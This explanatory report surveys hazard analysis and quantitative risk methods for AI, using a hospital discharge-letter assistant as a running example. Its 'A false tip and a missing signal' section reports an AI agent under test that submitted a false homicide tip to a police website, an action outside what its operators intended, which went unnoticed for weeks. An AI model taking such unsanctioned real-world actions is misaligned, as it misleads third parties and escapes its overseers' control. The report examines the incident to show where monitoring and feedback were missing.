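The later paper by Rismani and colleagues turns this kind of work into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which they developed by applying STPA to three systems. The first was the sepsis alert, a linear regression model under development in the Netherlands, where a doctor makes the final decision. The second was a Canadian project in which a reinforcement learning program, one that learns by trial and reward, sets insulin doses for diabetic patients without a person in the loop. The third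 was the use of image generators for storyboards, as in the 2023 study.

The researchers kept the four steps of STPA but had to interpret some of them differently. They widened the list of losses to include harms such as reduced creativity or diversity, because people disagree far more about what counts as harm from AI than about whether a plane crash is harmful. They also changed the system boundaries, drawing one around the development process and another around making and publishing a particular storyboard. A boundary around the model would have enclosed almost nothing that anyone could act on, because developers of image generators could choose the data and the filters but had little view of what the model had learned and little control over it. "Use of the demo" would have been too vague, since nobody can tell whether a hazard is controllable in an unspecified use. For the same reason,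 the hospital should analyse "writing and sending a discharge letter", not "use of the assistant".

PHASE allows a component's role in the control diagram to change. The sepsis alert is a source of advice if doctors may ignore it, but in effect it controls them if the hospital requires them to follow it. A component's official label may not show which role it has. For example, if junior doctors accept 99 of every 100 drafts from the assistant because questioning one makes them late, the assistant is closer to a controller than the hospital's policy suggests.

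Finding unsafe control actions needed the least change. For loss scenarios, the researchers added cases in which a model's abilities or uses change faster than the safeguards around it, through retraining, an update or wider use. They consider this specific to AI because traditional STPA deals with systems whose capabilities are fixed. That probably overstates the difference, since Leveson's theory already allows for controls that erode as an organisation changes, but it is still useful to look for these cases. At the hospital, the software team might check the dose display against one version of the model and never learn that the next version replaces "2×" with "twice daily", which the display cannot match.

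There is little evidence that PHASE works better than ordinary STPA. The researchers tested the guideline with students on a graduate course and revised it, but in the case studies no separate team used ordinary STPA on the same systems. PHASE also keeps some of STPA's weaknesses. It describes interactions in terms of control and feedback, which poorly describe two doctors discussing a case, and analysts can still leave out the social factors that the guideline is meant to bring in. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several different analysts do the work and comparing their lists.

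### A false tip and a missing signal

None of the three PHASE cases involves an AI agent, but an incident from 2026 shows how a control diagram might apply to one. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes several kinds of action that the company's Claude models should not have taken on real websites. In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip saying that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded, and they did not know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They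 called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

No component had to break for Claude to send Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. The instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). In an STPA, "submit a form" would be a control action, and one unsafe case is submitting it when the recipient may act on the contents.

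The diagram would also need feedback from the website to the people running the test. Evidently no such feedback reached them in time. Sizov's *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents* (2026, in Ukrainian) reports that Anthropic discovered the problems in a review of its models' activity that began in July, so the company found them after the fact. The control that worked was a police spam filter, which Anthropic had neither designed nor tested.

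In hindsight, it is easy to see where the missing arrow belongs, but nobody can know whether an STPA in June would have included it. The instructions already covered several related actions, so a team working through them in order would have had a good chance of considering forms. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In STPA's terms, it has withdrawn the control action until the feedback exists. The company describes the impact of the cases found so far as minimal, but without reliable monitoring it is hard to know how many cases there were.

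### What it costs and what it leaves out

STPA is laborious. The hospital's small table contains ten control actions, which makes 40 slots. If 30 of them apply and each has five plausible explanations, the team must write down 150 loss scenarios and turn them into requirements. In the text-to-image study, the lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours applying one method to one stage, even though the analyses were deliberately partial. For the insulin case, she also met two researchers monthly for eight months to learn how the system worked.

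This work leaves the hospital with a long, unranked list, because STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is. Leveson defends this by arguing that software does not wear out at a measurable rate, so any probability given to a design flaw or a misunderstanding would be mostly made up. The two antibiotic teams' poor agreement on their FMEA scores supports her argument. But a hospital that can afford only ten of its 150 fixes still has to choose among them, and it will be guessing at likelihoods whether or not it writes them down.

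It could start with the scenarios that lead to the worst losses and then, where possible, count how often each occurs. If the software team compares last month's drafts with the pharmacy system and finds eight wrong doses, while only one letter went out before the consultant had confirmed a dose, the display should come first. The hospital also needs the count because STPA alone cannot establish whether the new display will reduce wrong letters to its limit of five a year.

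### Language models as the analysts

Researchers have tried to reduce the labour by giving parts of STPA to language models, as Hong and colleagues proposed. Tetteh and colleagues describe cost as the main constraint on the method, and in July 2026 they released a tool that carries out all the steps. A language model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or give a reason why it does not apply. Eight automatic checks look for faults such as unverified safety standards and requirements too vague to test. The tool produces a report for distribution only after the errors are gone or an engineer has recorded a reason for overriding them.

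The slots prevent the model from skipping a type of unsafe action, but they cover only the controllers and actions in the model's diagram. If the diagram leaves out the family doctor, the tool will create no slots for that doctor, and the finished analysis will look just as complete.

The number of unsafe control actions listed depends heavily on the model. Tetteh and colleagues had models from five companies analyse an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The model that listed the fewest unsafe control actions averaged 45 per system, and the one that listed the most averaged 183. No safety engineers analysed or scored the same systems, so nobody knows how many of the extra entries were real hazards, or what all five models missed.

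The researchers then applied STPA to the tool itself, since a program that drafts safety analyses can also cause harm, for example by citing a nonexistent standard. The controllers include the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer on call. The researchers used the hazards to derive eight rules for running such a tool, including logging every call to a model, recording which version produced each result, and treating the system description as untrusted input. They wrote another 21 principles for the content of the analysis.

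To test whether the eight rules follow from the tool's design, Tetteh and colleagues had language models analyse the tool and searched the output for wording that matched each rule. A pair of strong models matched all eight rules and a weaker pair matched three, but both pairs had the rules in their instructions, so the strong pair's score is poor evidence that it derived them. Better evidence comes from the weaker pair, which matched six rules in one run and averaged 4.7 over three runs when it was not given the rules. The same pair matched all eight when the researchers gave it a longer description of the tool, which suggests that the score partly measures how much text there is to search. The researchers report these results openly and warn against treating the score as a measure of quality.

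Their test of the 21 content principles is more convincing. They wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented citations or excessive confidence, and graded the answers from 0 to 2. Adding the principles raised the average from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest barely changed it. However, they devised the grading themselves and tested only single answers, not whole analyses.

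All these experiments together cost only tens of dollars in model fees, but somebody still has to review the text. At five minutes each, reviewing 183 unsafe control actions takes about 15 hours, more than the lead researcher in the text-to-image study spent analysing a stage by hand. The hospital would probably do better to have its doctors, nurses and pharmacists draw the control diagram and then use a model to fill in the slots, because drawing the diagram takes local knowledge and every later step depends on it.

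## Modelling the path from hazard to harm and estimating its probability

A hospital that has identified 150 loss scenarios but can fund only ten fixes needs to know how often each scenario is likely to end in an injury. Analysts can estimate this with probabilistic risk assessment, in which they draw the path from a starting event to the harm and give each step a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes Rasmussen's 1975 reactor study as the first large-scale use of the method's two main diagrams, the fault tree and the event tree.

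Suppose the hospital now uses its assistant on every ward and issues 20,000 discharge summaries a year. A clinician signs each summary, and a pharmacist then checks it. The harm to estimate is an injury from a wrong dose.

### Fault trees

A fault tree puts the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes below. Here the top event is that a letter with a wrong dose leaves the hospital. An AND gate joins the three failures that must all occur: the draft contains a wrong dose, the clinician misses it, and the pharmacist misses it. Below the wrong dose, an OR gate joins two possible causes: the model may misread a correct record, or the record may be wrong.

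If the failures are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of the probabilities of the events below it. At an OR gate, the probability is one minus the probability that none of the causes occurs. If the model misreads the dose in 0.475% of drafts and copies a wrong dose from the record in another 0.025%, the probability at the OR gate is almost exactly 0.5%, or 100 wrong doses a year.

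Analysts then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event. This tree seems to have two, each consisting of one cause and both missed checks. However, a single failure is enough if the clinician and the pharmacist both check the letter against the patient's record and the record is wrong, because neither can see the error. An analyst will find this shorter cut set only by asking how people do the checks in practice. Touzet and colleagues suggest prioritising minimal cut sets because they are the most direct routes to failure.

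A fault tree also needs a top event that people can recognise when it happens. In one of Touzet and colleagues' examples, the top event is a disinformation campaign that "successfully destabilizes a democratic election", and the branches cover convincing fakes and failed oversight. Two analysts could agree on every branch and still disagree about whether the election had been destabilised.

### Event trees and bow-ties

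An event tree works forwards from a starting event and branches wherever a safeguard may succeed or fail. For the hospital, the branches on which things go wrong look like this:

| Step | Probability, given the steps before | Letters a year |
|---|---|---|
| The draft contains a wrong dose | 0.5% | 100 |
| The clinician misses it | 10% | 10 |
| The pharmacist misses it too | 20% | 2 |
| The patient is injured | 5% | 0.1 |

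The other branches account for the rest of the 100 letters. Clinicians correct 90, the pharmacist stops eight, and 1.9 reach a patient without causing injury. The hospital should therefore expect 0.1 injuries a year, or one every ten years. The general formula is

risk = frequency of the starting event × probability of the path × harm,

which here is 100 × (0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05) × 1 injury. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the whole path is one scenario with a likelihood and a consequence.

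Probabilistic risk assessment combines the two diagrams. The event tree shows the sequence, and analysts use a fault tree under each branch to estimate how likely that safeguard is to fail. In a reactor, the starting event might be a loss of coolant, and the branches show whether each safety system and operator action succeeds. At the hospital, the fault tree under the pharmacist's branch would include misreadings and letters that never reach the pharmacist's screen.

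A bow-tie diagram has a critical event at its centre, such as "a signed letter contains a wrong dose", with a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. Controls are drawn as barriers across the lines. At the hospital, clear labels on the medicines lists and the clinician's reading belong on the left, while the pharmacist's check and a follow-up call to the patient belong on the right. Staff can quickly see which barriers they are responsible for. However, the barriers look separate even when they depend on the same record.

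### When the holes line up

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an error causes harm only if it passes through a hole in every slice. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a course for health workers, teaches that the holes in several slices usually do not line up. RCEMLearning's *Swiss Cheese Model* distinguishes two kinds of hole. Active failures are unsafe acts, such as signing a wrong dose, by people in direct contact with the patient or system. Latent conditions, such as understaffing, come from how people design or manage the system.

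Latent conditions can make safeguards fail on the same cases. If the pharmacist misses 60% of the wrong doses that the clinician missed, instead of 20%, six wrong letters a year reach patients. The expected number of injuries then rises from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, or about one every three years.

This can happen without the pharmacist becoming any less careful. Of the 100 wrong doses, five come from a wrong record, and the clinician and pharmacist both miss all five. The clinician also misses five of the other 95, and the pharmacist misses one of those. The pharmacist therefore misses six of the ten errors that got past the clinician, or 60%, while still catching four out of five ordinary errors. As with the AI agent that checks drafts, testing with planted errors would give a miss rate of only 20%, and so an estimated risk one third of the true risk.

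The distinction also changes what the hospital should fix. Correcting the wrong records would remove five of the six dangerous letters and reduce injuries to 0.05 a year. Training the pharmacist to miss half as many ordinary errors would reduce injuries only to about 0.28 a year.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) measures a control by dividing the probability of catastrophe without it by the probability with it. By that measure, the pharmacist's check reduces the probability by a factor of 5 if its failures are independent of the clinician's, but only by about 1.7 if it misses 60% of what the clinician misses. The paper allows analysts to multiply these factors when the controls act roughly separately, but requires a joint model when the controls overlap.

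Estimating the overlap takes a lot of data, and only ten wrong doses a year get past the clinician. If the pharmacist misses six of them, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 26% to 88%, or 0.13 to 0.44 injuries a year.

The same problem affects models of how people might misuse AI. A language model that helps with one step of an attack probably helps with others, so the steps become easier together. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models still assume independence, and that this is rarely justified. Modelling every dependence takes a lot of work, since five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45.

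### Asking experts for the missing numbers

The hospital can count errors, but it may have no data on how often a wrong dose injures someone. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get such numbers from people who know the subject. In the Delphi method, which Koessler and Schuett recommend to AI companies, experts see anonymous feedback from one another between rounds of estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) notes that later protocols added ways to give more weight to experts who perform better.

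One modified version is the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts make private estimates, discuss them as a group and privately revise them, and the organisers then combine the results. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Letting experts state their own confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence, but it won't help if all the hospital's experts trained under the same consultant and share a mistaken impression.

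Combining the answers takes some care. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, fit a curve called a PERT distribution to quantities that have no natural upper limit. Its mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose an expert thinks a gang most likely makes two attacks a year, but that the number could be anywhere from 1 to 15. The mean is then (1 + 4 × 2 + 15) / 6, or four attacks, twice the best guess. An analyst who multiplied best guesses together would underestimate the expected harm whenever those guesses could be too low by more than they could be too high.

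### Monte Carlo simulation and Bayesian networks

Suppose the hospital's experts disagree about two numbers. The pharmacist may miss 20% or 60% of the ten wrong letters each year, and 2% or 8% of the missed letters may cause injury. If all four combinations are equally likely, the possible results are 0.04, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.48 injuries a year, with an average of 0.2. Real models have many more uncertain numbers, each with a continuous range, so nobody can list every combination. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each number from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst can then report how often the result exceeded a given level.

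The draws also have to preserve the links between each expert's estimates. If the experts who expect more misses also expect more injuries, only 0.04 and 0.48 remain, and the average rises to 0.26. Murray and colleagues therefore take all the values for each draw from a single expert.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a probability for every combination of its causes. In the hospital's network, arrows would run from "the record is wrong" to both missed checks. Analysts can also use the network to reason from evidence back to causes. For a wrong dose that nobody has checked yet, the probability that the record is wrong is 5 in 100. Once both people have missed the error, that probability rises to 5 in 6, so an investigator should start with the record.

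*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when AI-enabled cyber risk has crossed a limit, with new observations correcting the experts' initial assumptions. These networks can require many probabilities. A yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly show that clinicians read AI drafts less closely as the drafts improve.

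### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI, whose researchers include Campos and Touzet, published a method that combines these techniques, along with a first application to cyber crime.

| Step | What the analysts do | In the cyber models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Combine types of attacker, target and attack, and keep a representative few | Nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage |
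| 2. Build a model of each | Break the risk into factors that someone can estimate | Number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success, damage per success |
| 3. Estimate the risk without AI | Use past rates and case studies | Threat reports and statistics, with an expert reviewing each model |
| 4. Choose indicators | Find measurements of AI ability that bear on the factors | Two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench |
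| 5. Estimate what AI adds | Ask experts how each factor changes as AI ability rises | Nine human experts for one scenario, simulated experts for the others |
| 6. Combine the estimates | Run a Monte Carlo simulation through a Bayesian network | Expected damage in dollars a year |

In the third step, the team tested the reviewing by falsifying three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to the three false ones, which shows that he read closely but is weak evidence that the other nine were right.

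The fifth step is the most speculative. Experts imagine an AI system that can solve every test task up to a certain difficulty but usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate, for example, how many criminal groups would attempt a given kind of attack if they had that system. No data connect the test score to the number of groups, so the experts rely entirely on judgement to link them.

The models also make simplifications that affect the results. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, which leaves out any protection from the developer's safeguards, and they do not model defenders' responses in detail. Each step either succeeds or fails, and an attack succeeds only if every step does. The method captures some of the dependence between steps by making each step's probability depend on the previous step and on the test score. However, it does not link the number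 of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people.

### What nine experts and a language model estimated

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine agreed to take part. These experts estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, a full set would be 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a reason. The experts did two rounds.

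To cover the other eight scenarios, the team used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert reviewed all the values for plausibility. The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare their estimates with the human estimates.

The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that a step succeeds, were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates compounds these gaps, so if three factors were each 70% too low, the product would be about 97% too low. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was indeed much higher than the simulated experts', in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

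The simulated experts also agreed more than the humans did, perhaps because one model simulated all five. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less added risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt stated that it could solve all the easier ones too. The humans made mistakes as well. One seems to have ignored the starting value and gave a number three times lower, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

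In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled expected loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, which the simulated experts attributed partly to AI's help with writing personalised emails and collecting information about targets. The estimated risks were significantly higher still when the AI could solve all the test tasks. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

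Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The estimates without AI often had a long upper tail, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. In the earlier example of the gang, cutting the top of the range from 15 attacks to 4 lowers the mean from 4 to about 2.2, although the best guess is still 2. Part of the apparent fall in losses may therefore come from how a language model estimates ranges.

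Murray and colleagues do not currently recommend using the exact numbers for decisions, but they consider the results useful for comparisons and for the direction of effects. The two declines suggest caution about direction too. Eight of the nine results come from experts simulated by one language model, so the count of "seven out of nine" mostly reflects that model's estimates.

The results are also dated, because the risk models' "state of the art" setting describes a much weaker AI than attackers can use now. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task the best AI models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The institute's estimate in November 2025 had been eight months, and newer AI models have since surpassed the earlier projections.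 At 4.7 months per doubling, the length would grow about eightfold between October 2025 and December 2026.

In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI accepted that relying on two sets of tests was probably the method's main limitation. Some experts had objected that the task they were shown was barely related to the step they were estimating. SaferAI is adding other indicators, including more realistic exercises and records of incidents.

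GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts a narrower question, about one AI capability and one kind of attack, a self-spreading program. Their median estimate of the probability that at least one worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed the capability was widely available. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most. Still, estimating the probability of losses this large gives decision-makers some information about extreme outcomes, which SaferAI's expected annual damage can hide. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

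### Replacing an opinion with an experiment

Experiments can supply some of the numbers that experts would otherwise estimate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together represented the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

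Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. But with so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial would need more than 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

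The trial showed signs of a smaller benefit. The group with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached each of 21 stages, out of 22 tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be a modest hindrance or a doubling, but a fivefold increase looks unlikely for those models and users.

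The trial also provides a rare check on expert forecasts. Specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had forecast completion rates of 12% without language models and 27% with them. The 27% forecast was about five times the observed rate. A risk model that used it would have contained a large error before anyone estimated the later steps.

Computer-based tests would have been a poor substitute for the trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as beginners with only the internet. An assessor who used 4.16 as the multiplier for laboratory success, instead of the trial's 1.42, would estimate nearly three times as much risk. Answering questions and handling cells are different tasks, and both could matter to someone planning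 an attack.

Much of the path must still be estimated from opinion, because the experiment left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and AI companies have since replaced the models it tested. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Nobody can test that link with a trial. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the results, but they saw one another's forecasts at the same time, so conformity may explain some of the agreement.

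### Does a number make the estimate worse?

Critics object that figures like these look more precise than the evidence allows. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that detailed models can create a false sense of accuracy when data are sparse, because the results depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, also warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look exact. In an extreme case, Karim and colleagues' simulation of a warehouse robot produces a residual-risk score of 2,563,283. They explain that the score is only for comparisons and is not in units of money or physical loss, but a manager who sees a seven-digit score may miss that explanation.

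Murray and colleagues reply that explicit numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree, and their own study supports this. The human and simulated experts could all have agreed that AI "significantly" increases the risk of ransomware. Their numbers showed that they mostly agreed about the chance of success but disagreed about how many attacks there would be and how much damage they would do, so researchers can now look for better evidence on those two factors. In the biology trial, a forecast of "substantial uplift" would have been hard to refute, but the forecast of 27% could be checked and was wrong.

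This defence works only if the report shows the disagreement. An average of nine experts' answers hides it, and so does a single figure without a range. A workbook that adapts probabilistic assessment to AI avoids some false precision by using broad bands for likelihood and severity. Jackson and colleagues favour building several models with different structures and checking whether their results agree, as weather forecasters do. They note that two models may give very different totals and still rank the possible fixes in the same order.

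A model can rank safety measures reliably even when its estimate of the total risk is unreliable. In the hospital's model, the least certain number is the 5% chance that a dangerous letter leads to injury. If the true figure is 1%, the hospital should expect 0.06 injuries a year, and if it is 20%, 1.2. Whether the risk is within a limit may therefore depend entirely on that guess. Correcting the wrong records removes five of the six dangerous letters in either case, so it remains a better choice than retraining the pharmacist. But a change in the number of record errors could reverse the ranking, so the hospital should focus on measuring that.

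Simulated experts raise a further difficulty, because a language model is helping to estimate the risk from language models. Jackson and colleagues, several of them SaferAI researchers, warn that more capable models might systematically bias their answers, especially where there is little outside evidence to check them. Recent studies have found that simulated experts' estimates correlate well with human ones. That is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out systematic bias, because the correlation would be perfect even if every simulated estimate were a tenth of the human one.

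Models of catastrophic AI risk also cannot be checked against past events, as insurers check flood models against flood records, because the catastrophes they describe have not occurred. Even for ordinary cyber crime, records of damage vary widely between sources, and AI capabilities, attackers and defences all change at the same time. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before future cyber experiments and compare them with the results. Jackson and colleagues suggest validating parts of a model when nobody can validate the whole.

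The hospital could do the same by counting the wrong letters that get past both checks. This would be much faster than waiting for injuries, because even at 0.3 injuries a year, the hospital has about a 40% chance of seeing none in three years. A full audit over three years should find about six of these letters if the checks fail independently, and about 18 if the pharmacist misses 60% of what the clinician missed. The auditors would have to compare each letter with what the patient was actually taking, because a wrong record would mislead them too.

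## Rating scales, risk matrices and decisions without probabilities

Few organisations build a probability model for every entry in their risk register. Most ask staff to rate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, and then look up the pair of ratings in a grid called a risk matrix. A hospital could rate fifty entries this way in a day or two.

### Words, scores and numbers

Rating scales differ in how precisely they define their bands. *Safety Risk Matrices*, the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page for defence projects, gives examples of three types. A qualitative scale uses only words, such as "remote" or "severe". A semi-quantitative scale adds a rough figure, such as "likely to occur once per year on one site". A quantitative scale sets numerical limits, such as a chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows all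 three.

East London NHS Foundation Trust's *Risk Grading Matrix* (2022) is a typical semi-quantitative scheme. It scores likelihood as 1 (once in 100 years), 2 (once in ten years), 3 (once a year), 4 (once a month) or 5 (once in four days). Consequence scores range from 1, an injury that needs little or no treatment, to 5, a death or several permanent injuries. Staff multiply the two scores, and the product determines which level of management deals with the risk.

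In the previous section's model, a wrong dose injured one patient every ten years, so its likelihood score is 2. If the injury is a long-term disability, the consequence score is 4 and the risk score is 8. If the pharmacist and the clinician tend to miss the same errors, the rate rises to one injury every three years. That rate falls between likelihood scores 2 and 3, so staff could defend a risk score of either 8 or 12. ELFT warns that the scores are not meant as a precise mathematical measure of risk.

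Multiplying ranks causes the same problem here as it does in risk priority numbers. If each step on both scales represented a tenfold increase, risks rated 5 for likelihood and 1 for consequence, 3 and 3, or 1 and 5 would all have the same expected harm, but multiplying their ranks would give 5, 9 and 5. Adding the ranks gives 6 each time. The International Maritime Organization's example matrix adds them, and as the UK Ministry of Defence explains, the sum then behaves like the logarithm of the risk.

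The rating given to a borderline case can also greatly affect the amount of development work. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, discusses ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard. The standard's examples give one exposure rating to situations that most drivers meet a few times a year and the next rating to those that an average driver meets at least once a month. It is unclear which rating fits a situation that occurs six times a year. According to Krisper, lowering a borderline score can move a component down one safety level, which can halve the work of developing it.

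### How a matrix can reverse two risks

The risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a matrix can also put risks in the wrong order when everyone has rated them correctly. Consider a matrix with likelihood bands split at 1% and 10% and loss bands split at $10,000 and $1 million, coloured in a common way:

| Likelihood | Loss under $10,000 | $10,000 to $1 million | Over $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Medium | High | High |
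| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

A 9% chance of losing $900,000 falls in the middle cell of the matrix, so its rating is medium. An 11% chance of losing $12,000 falls in the cell above, so its rating is high. But the expected loss is $81,000 in the first case and $1,320 in the second, so an organisation that follows the matrix would deal first with the risk whose expected loss is about 61 times smaller.

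This happens because the two cells overlap. The middle cell covers expected losses from $100 to $100,000, and the one above it covers expected losses from $1,000 to $1 million. Krisper repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses a real matrix from US military standard 882C. A leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour, which adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, is rated medium, while a leak of ten pounds once a week is rated high.

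Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, reports that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many of the other pairs get the same rating. Cox adds that ratings are a poor basis for allocating money, and that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings because the categories need interpretation.

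Risk matrices perform worst when likelihood falls as severity rises. Suppose a two-by-two matrix splits both scales at 0.5, and each risk's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A risk with likelihood 0.7 and severity 0.05 has a product of 0.035 but is rated medium because its likelihood is high. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 has a product of 0.14 but is rated low. Every medium risk in this set is smaller than every low one, so a random ranking would be better. Real risk registers often have a milder version of this pattern, including those for generative AI, where small errors are common and catastrophes are rare.

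### Cox's conditions for a usable matrix

Cox also worked out what a matrix would need to avoid the worst errors. A blog post, Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), explains three conditions:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red (high) cell is larger than every risk in a green (low) cell.
- **Betweenness:** if likelihood and consequence both rise gradually, the rating cannot jump from green to red without passing through a middle colour.
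- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size get the same colour, as far as possible. Cox enforces this only for red and green, because no grid can achieve it everywhere.

The first condition means that red and green cells cannot share an edge. Risks with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, since a larger loss has to come with a lower probability. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so a curve that crosses the edge between a red and a green cell leaves part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it. Some green risks then have a higher expected loss than some red ones.

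Together, the three conditions allow only one way to colour a three-by-three matrix with three colours. The bottom row and left column are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow. Under that colouring, the $81,000 risk and the $1,320 risk are both yellow, so the matrix no longer ranks them in the wrong order but gives them the same rating.

With the bands above, even this colouring is safe only if no loss can exceed $10 million. The smallest red risk is a 10% chance of losing $1 million, an expected loss of $100,000. A 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion has an expected loss of $5 million but falls in the bottom row, which is green. For AI risks with no clear upper limit on severity, an assessor who follows Cox's colouring will put unlikely catastrophes in the lowest category. An older British defence standard, which the Ministry of Defence's guidance reproduces,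 places even "incredible" catastrophes one class above the lowest. This breaks Cox's rule but seems wiser when the top severity band has no upper limit.

### Matrices as aids to discussion

Defenders of matrices mostly accept these limits and argue that the ranking is not the main benefit. The risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) writes that matrices keep workshop participants on track and prompt discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Suppose a pharmacist at the hospital rates a wrong dose as "likely" and a consultant rates it as "unlikely". They may discover that the pharmacist means errors in drafts and the consultant means injured patients. The hospital would then know it needs two entries in its register.

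But people do not always resolve such differences by talking. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, studied ratings of public leisure activities and found that assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings. The ratings still varied widely after long reflection, and Ball and Watt trace the differences to people's beliefs and worldviews. Averaging the ratings in a workshop would hide this disagreement.

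Matrices are also harder to understand than they look. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants in total and found that a matrix was not always better than a short text. People understood the matrix better when its labels increased in proportion to the quantities they represented, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The first experiment recruited members of the public, so professional risk managers might do better. However, Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which only 56% of ecologists correctly read graphs with logarithmic scales, compared with 93% for graphs with ordinary scales.

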